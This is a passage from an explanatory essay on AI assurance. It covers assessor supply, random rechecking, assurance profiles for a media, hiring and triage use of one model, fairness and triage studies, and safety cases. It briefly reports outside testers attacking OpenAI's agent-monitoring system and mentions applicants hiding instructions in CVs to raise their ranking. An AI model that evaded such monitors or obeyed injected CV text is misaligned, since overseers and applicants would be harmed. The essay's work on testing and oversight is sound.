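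The UK has made some progress since then, mostly towards making AI assurance a profession. The consortium that is supposed to prepare for this started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It is due to draft the code of ethics and skills framework, and to map the information that assessors need. The government planned for certification or registration of individuals to come later, so an employer that hires an auditor now probably still has to judge competence from references and past reports. In the roadmap, the government also promised £11m for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

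The auditors in Gujarat were certified too, which is a reason not to expect too much from any of these schemes. Certification can show that an assessor is able to do the work, but it is weaker evidence that the assessor will give bad news to a paying client. Accreditation also covers impartiality, but an inspector who reviews an assessor's conflict-of-interest policy will learn less about the assessor's honesty than one who repeats some of the assessor's measurements.

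### Too few assessors for every system

If every system needed an independent assessor, there would not be enough qualified people to do the work. The UK government estimated that the country's AI assurance sector employed 12,500 people, but fairly few of the companies sold third-party assurance. Firms said they struggled to find staff who knew machine learning, law and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms trained auditors themselves because relevant courses were expensive or of little practical use.

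The shortage is worse at the frontier, where the Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The main constraint may be a lack of people who understand the newest models, rather than a lack of money. According to METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but funding cannot quickly increase the number of people with this expertise.

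Apollo's team of six will use 24 person-months in its four-month pilot. If a simpler review took half a person-month, the same team could complete 48 in that time. A regulator that demanded the deepest assessment for every system would therefore leave most systems waiting or use assessors who weren't ready for the work.

Stricter independence rules further reduce the supply of qualified judges, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. A cooling-off period reduces the conflict of interest, but it excludes these people while their knowledge is fresh, and AI changes a lot in a year.

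A small team can produce a useful assessment. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A single METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March. Assessors who are allowed to attack a system may sometimes learn more in three weeks than they would from three months of reading about it.

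Regulators could also let companies do most assessments themselves and have independent teams repeat a random sample. Suppose outsiders recheck one assessment in five and always recognise a false one. A dishonest company then has a 20% chance of being caught. In the earlier example from Srivastava's model of cheating, the chance of detection had to reach 34% to deter a company. A 20% chance would be enough only if the penalty rose from 3 to 6.5. Rechecking a sample can therefore save assessors a lot of time, but only if somebody is willing to impose much larger penalties.

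A later experiment in Gujarat shows a limit to random checks. Duflo and her colleagues reported in 2018 that the regulator had roughly doubled its inspections of some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, but pollution barely fell. The researchers concluded that inspectors had already used their own judgement to find the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less.

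A regulator should probably recheck a few assessments at random, so that no company can count on being left alone, and choose the rest by judgement. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The regulator could also choose cases where the company would bear little of the loss. An employer's tool for suggesting training courses could then go years without an outside assessor, while a recruitment tool with a reported impact ratio of 0.81 would be among the first to be rechecked.

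## Setting the assurance for three uses of one AI model

Suppose three organisations build on the same general-purpose language model. A media app uses it to recommend articles to 5 million readers. An employer uses it to rank job applicants. A hospital uses it to advise emergency nurses on how urgently patients need care. The thresholds and amounts of evidence in the table only illustrate one way to apply the three factors.

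| Claim | Risk | Measurable? | Evidence | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media, accuracy: articles match readers' interests | Low | Yes | A week's comparison with the old recommendations | The company | The company | Complaints rise |
| Media, security: nobody can extract a reader's history | High | Partly | Two weeks of attacks by outside testers | Data protection law, then the company | A security firm | New tool or data source |
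| Media, wider effects: readers rarely see false health advice | Low per person, high in total | Partly | At least 30,000 sampled recommendations | An outside panel of doctors and readers | University researchers | Rapid growth, or a health scare |
| Hiring, accuracy: better-qualified applicants rank higher | High | For clear differences | 300 pairs of applications per type of job | The employer | The employer, with an outsider repeating a sample | New type of job |
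| Hiring, security: hidden text in a CV does not raise its rank | Medium | For known tricks | A few days of attempted cheating | The employer | The vendor, then an outside tester | New trick or file format |
| Hiring, equal treatment: gaps between groups stay within a limit | High | The gaps, but not the right limit | Thousands of applications with swapped names, plus results for real applicants | The law, then the employer after consulting applicants | An auditor the vendor did not choose | New model version or country |
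| Hiring, wider effects: the same people are not shut out of many jobs | Unknown | Barely | Impact assessment and pooled data from several employers | A regulator | Researchers | More employers adopt the model |
| Triage, accuracy: the model misses at most 1 emergency in 100 | Very high | Partly | At least 299 emergencies, then a supervised trial | Senior clinicians, within the regulator's rules | Clinicians from another hospital | New model version, hospital or protocol |
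| Triage, security: an attack or outage does not delay care | High | Partly | Outage drills and attacks by outside testers | The hospital | A security firm | New connection to hospital systems |
| Triage, equal treatment: no group's miss rate is above 1 in 100 | Very high | Partly | At least 299 emergencies per group, plus tests of instruments | The regulator, with patients | Clinicians from another hospital | New language, patient group or instrument |
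| Triage, wider effects: nurses still catch emergencies the model misses | Very high | Yes | Planted errors in training shifts every three months | The chief nurse | The hospital's safety team | Heavier workload or many new staff |

### A profile instead of a level

The EU's AI Act puts the hiring and triage uses in the same category, because Annex III lists both recruitment and emergency patient triage. The Act would place few requirements on the media app. These categories are a reasonable first guide to how much harm each use could do, but they don't determine how deeply to check a particular claim. Outside testers should probably spend longer attacking the media app than the employer's tool, because a reading history can reveal that somebody is ill or planning to leave a spouse, while an applicant who hides flattering instructions in a CV mostly gains an undeserved interview.

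Each claim about a system needs its own depth of assurance, so a system has a profile of depths instead of one level. If the media company chose one depth for its whole system, it would either pay outsiders to check whether football fans are shown enough football articles or rely on a quick internal test of how the system handles reading histories. A profile also shows which work the organisations can share. One audit of how the developer protects its servers could serve all three, but a good result on recommending articles is not evidence that the model can recognise a heart attack.

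Fairness results don't transfer well between uses either. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests, mostly about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, with different names on otherwise identical files. No demographic difference was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the researchers could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four people. The evidence was weakest in triage, where a mistake could do the most harm, because the test was too imprecise to detect a penalty much smaller than 0.23 places.

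Vohra and Ravikiran found that the order of the list mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured, with candidates listed first gaining 0.11 places. An employer should shuffle the order both when testing the tool and when using it. They also warn that clearing a model in one format, such as scoring applicants one at a time, does not clear it for another, such as ranking them side by side.

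### What the employer can settle by testing

Ranking applicants is hard to test because employers seldom know who the best one was. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. With three extra qualifications, GPT-5 chose the better candidate at least 98% of the time. With one, it did so 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the CVs. For most of the models tested, the typical failure was refusing to choose, which takes up a recruiter's time but doesn't reject any applicant.

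Scores fell by nine percentage points on average when the researchers used real CVs. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better, but the method covers only pairs in which one applicant is clearly better. In most real pairs, each applicant has something the other lacks, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

Setting the limit on gaps between groups takes legal judgement as well as statistics. *PopResume* (2026) separates gaps that arise through job-relevant qualifications, which the law may permit, from gaps that arise through stand-ins for race or sex, which it does not. A statistician can estimate the size of each, but the employer and its lawyers have to decide whether, for example, a driving licence is relevant to an office job.

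### High risk with nothing firm to measure

In triage, a mistake can kill, and tests on completed patient records can mislead because a nurse has no such record when a patient arrives. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' urgency ratings with the correct ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 on completed records. In 50 simulated conversations where the models could decide when they had heard enough, the best model scored 0.30. Three clinicians who read the same conversations scored 0.89 to 0.94.

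The models relied on the patient's opening complaint, and removing later questions and answers barely changed their scores. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those in this study and may do better. The hospital would still have to test its own model on conversations, because a good score on records would not show how well the model handles conversations.

The hospital would then find that experts disagree about the right answers. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flags urgent messages for nurses at Noora Health, a nonprofit that answers more than 50,000 medical queries a month. Two clinicians labelled 769 messages as emergencies or not and agreed on 83% of them. Where they disagreed, the senior clinician's label counted as correct. If experts disagree about one message in six, then however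 many cases the hospital tests, it cannot firmly establish that its model misses at most one emergency in 100, because the result depends on whose labels it uses.

Data from live use can also make a system look better than it is. In the Noora Health test, clinicians judged that 38% of the messages the system flagged were not emergencies. In live use, nurses marked only 17.8% of its flags as wrong. Emergencies were probably rarer there, which would normally raise the share of false alarms. Busy nurses may not have marked every false alarm, and they could also overlook emergencies the system missed. Noora Health is setting up a process to check the nurses' corrections.

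Bias in the instruments can also complicate equal treatment. According to *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, read too high on darker skin. A model that treated identical readings identically would pass a test that swaps patients' names but still miss more emergencies among Black patients.

The hospital should therefore accept a weaker conclusion than it would like, state it honestly and add safeguards that work even if the model is worse than the tests suggest. For example, nurses could record their own rating before they see the model's. Asking for help only when the model reports low confidence would be a poor safeguard, because *ELICITED* (2026) found that a model can make a large triage error without reporting lower confidence.

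### Small risks to millions of people

The CDEI was right that a media app's recommendations need only light assurance if we consider the risk to a single reader. But Dstl points out that exposure to a risk grows as people use a system more widely and for longer. Suppose false health advice in recommended articles leads one reader in 100,000 each year to stop taking a medicine they need. An app with 5,000 readers would cause one case every 20 years, and an app with 5 million would cause 50 a year.

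The company could not detect the effect on those 50 people with an experiment. Suppose 2% of readers stop taking a medicine each year for other reasons. If the company gave half its readers the model's recommendations and the other half a plain list of the latest articles, about 50,000 people in each half would still stop for those other reasons. The two totals would typically differ by a few hundred by chance alone, which would hide the 25 extra cases in the group that got recommendations.

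It is easier to measure how often the app recommends false health advice. If reviewers check 30,000 random recommendations and find none, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. At ten recommendations per reader per day, that could still mean 5,000 false recommendations a day, so the threshold should depend on the total harm and not just the rate. Somebody other than the company should set it, because each reader has too little at stake to complain and the company would bear little of the loss.

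Political effects are harder to measure. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months around the 2020 US election. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The result is somewhat reassuring about individual users, but the experiment did not test what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once.

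Hiring has a similar problem. If 50 employers use the same model, all 50 may reject an applicant it underrates, whereas a few of 50 recruiters with different prejudices would probably interview her. One employer's audit cannot reveal this, so a regulator would have to pool data from many employers.

### When only the seller understands the system

A triage vendor probably knows its system's weaknesses best, but it earns money only if hospitals buy the system. The hospital can use that knowledge without letting the vendor judge its own work. The vendor would hand over its failed tests and explain where it expects problems. The hospital's clinicians would then choose test cases, keep them secret from the vendor and ask clinicians elsewhere to mark the system's answers.

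Where possible, it is better to build the system so that other people can understand it. Noora Health's original system used a language model to decide whether a message was an emergency. In the new system, the model only translates the message and picks out symptoms and details about the patient, such as the stage of pregnancy. The system then applies fixed rules written by clinicians to make the decision. There were initially 231 rules. Under one of them, burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency if the patient also has a fever.

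Clinicians can now see which step failed. One message reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The model identified the symptom correctly, but the rule applied only to women already enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies, so the system missed the emergency. The clinicians could fix the rule themselves, but they would also need the machine-learning team to fix a mistake in identifying symptoms. Knowing which step failed therefore makes it easier to decide who is responsible for an error.

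### Narrowing or refusing the use

Noora Health also narrowed the model's task from recognising emergencies to picking out symptoms, which is much easier to check. In the test, the new system caught 81% of emergencies, compared with 57% for the old one. The model caught 84% when it received the same rules and still made the decision itself, so most of the improvement came from the rules. Narrowing the task made errors easier to trace but did not make the system measurably more accurate.

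The new system still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies in the test. It would be dangerous as the only safeguard, so nurses and doctors make the final decisions. Jagga and colleagues mostly work for Noora Health, so this is also first-party evidence. A randomised trial of the wider service will measure patient outcomes, but it has not yet taken place.

Narrowing a use can remove a claim that would otherwise need evidence. If the media company stopped recommending health articles automatically, it would not need anyone to check thousands of them for false advice. The employer could use the model to highlight qualifications for a recruiter instead of ranking applicants. The employer would still have to test whether the model overlooks qualifications, but would no longer have to show that it weighs them correctly.

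More checking is pointless when no result would change the decision. Suppose the hospital's vendor proposes letting the model send patients home without a nurse seeing them. More tests on old cases would not resolve the hospital's doubts, which concern patients who deteriorate at home, unusual illnesses and cases on which experts disagree. A trial large enough to resolve those doubts would expose patients to the danger in question. The hospital should refuse this use, because another favourable report would mainly make people more comfortable with the risk without reducing it.

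The employer should likewise not let the model reject applicants because it predicts they would leave within five years. Checking those predictions would take five years and would be possible only for the people the employer hired. By then, the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times.

Refusing every use of the model could also harm patients by leaving some waiting dangerously long. According to *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice*, an AI triage system in one Chinese emergency department cut average triage time by 23% and helped staff identify patients who needed immediate treatment. A hospital therefore has good reason to look for a narrower use before refusing the model entirely.

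### What should reopen a claim

Dstl advises retesting after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware. Repeating every check would be expensive, but with a profile, testers can repeat only the checks that a change affects. For example, a new file format might let applicants hide text in a new way, but past fairness results would still hold unless the tool read the new files less accurately.

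Almost every claim about a model's output should be checked again when the model is replaced. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with more than 24,000 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with white-sounding names over those with Black-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points in interview invitations. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. An employer that corrected for the 2023 model's bias and kept the correction would have made the 2024 model's bias worse. The employer's contract should therefore require the vendor to announce model changes in advance.

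Moving a model to a new place can matter as much. The review of emergency nursing reports research from Lebanon in which AI triage needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, languages and ways of describing illness. In hiring, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the evidence on bias in India as thin and mixed. Some studies found that models favoured dominant-caste names, while another found no significant effect of caste, gender or region. An American audit that swapped names on applications would not have tested for caste.

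The assurance a use needs can change without any change to the software. The media app might grow from 5,000 readers to 5 million, or the hospital's nurses might stop making their own judgement because the model is usually right. Somebody has to watch for these changes, and the person who sets the threshold is a sensible choice because they know what assumptions they based it on.

Smaller changes may need only a small check. By the time Jagga and colleagues wrote, Noora Health's clinicians had added 48 rules without repeating the full evaluation of the language model. This was reasonable because the model's task had not changed. But one of the original rules caused false alarms by treating any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency, so the clinicians should at least test each new rule on past messages.

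### Assurance cases

After an organisation has checked each claim, it still has to decide whether the results together justify using the system. An assurance case, such as Waymo's safety case, is a structured argument for that decision. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a case as starting with a goal, such as safety. The organisation then sets out claims about the properties the system needs to reach that goal, evidence for those claims, and arguments for why the evidence is good enough.

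Part of the hospital's case might look like this:

- Goal: patients who need urgent care get it in time.
- Claim: the model recognises emergencies in conversations with nurses.
- Evidence: it recognised all 299 emergencies in a test.
- Argument: the conversations came from this hospital's own patients, so the result should hold here.

Writing down the argument lets people challenge it. A nurse might point out that all the test conversations took place during the day, while many of the patients who are hardest to assess arrive drunk on Saturday nights.

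A case also shows how small doubts add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be 70%, and with 98% it would be 87%. Few people could say whether they were 98% or 99.3% sure of something, so an overall figure is much less precise than it looks. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can help, because the claim may still have support if one fails.

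### Arguing for a decision already made

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to justify what they already intend to do. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturers had spent four years on the safety case but had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that caused the fire. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had taken part.

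The Nimrod inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A company that has already announced an AI product's launch date is under similar pressure. Its staff can usually find evidence for the claims they choose to include and can leave out any that would fail. Sujan (2016) also cites studies suggesting there was little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

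Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who operate the equipment to have a major role in writing them. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for flaws because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The hospital could do both, with its nurses helping to write its case and clinicians from elsewhere looking for flaws in it.

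*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and recording the answer to each one. It also describes a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. The hospital's counter-case would be the best available argument that the model will delay somebody's urgent care. If the counter-case contained only weak objections, the hospital would have reason to suspect that its author had not tried hard.

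The hospital can also decide before the test which results would stop the launch, so that bad results are harder to explain away. For example, it could test the model on 473 emergencies and agree not to launch if it misses two or more. Managers could still overrule the agreement, but everyone who had read it would know.
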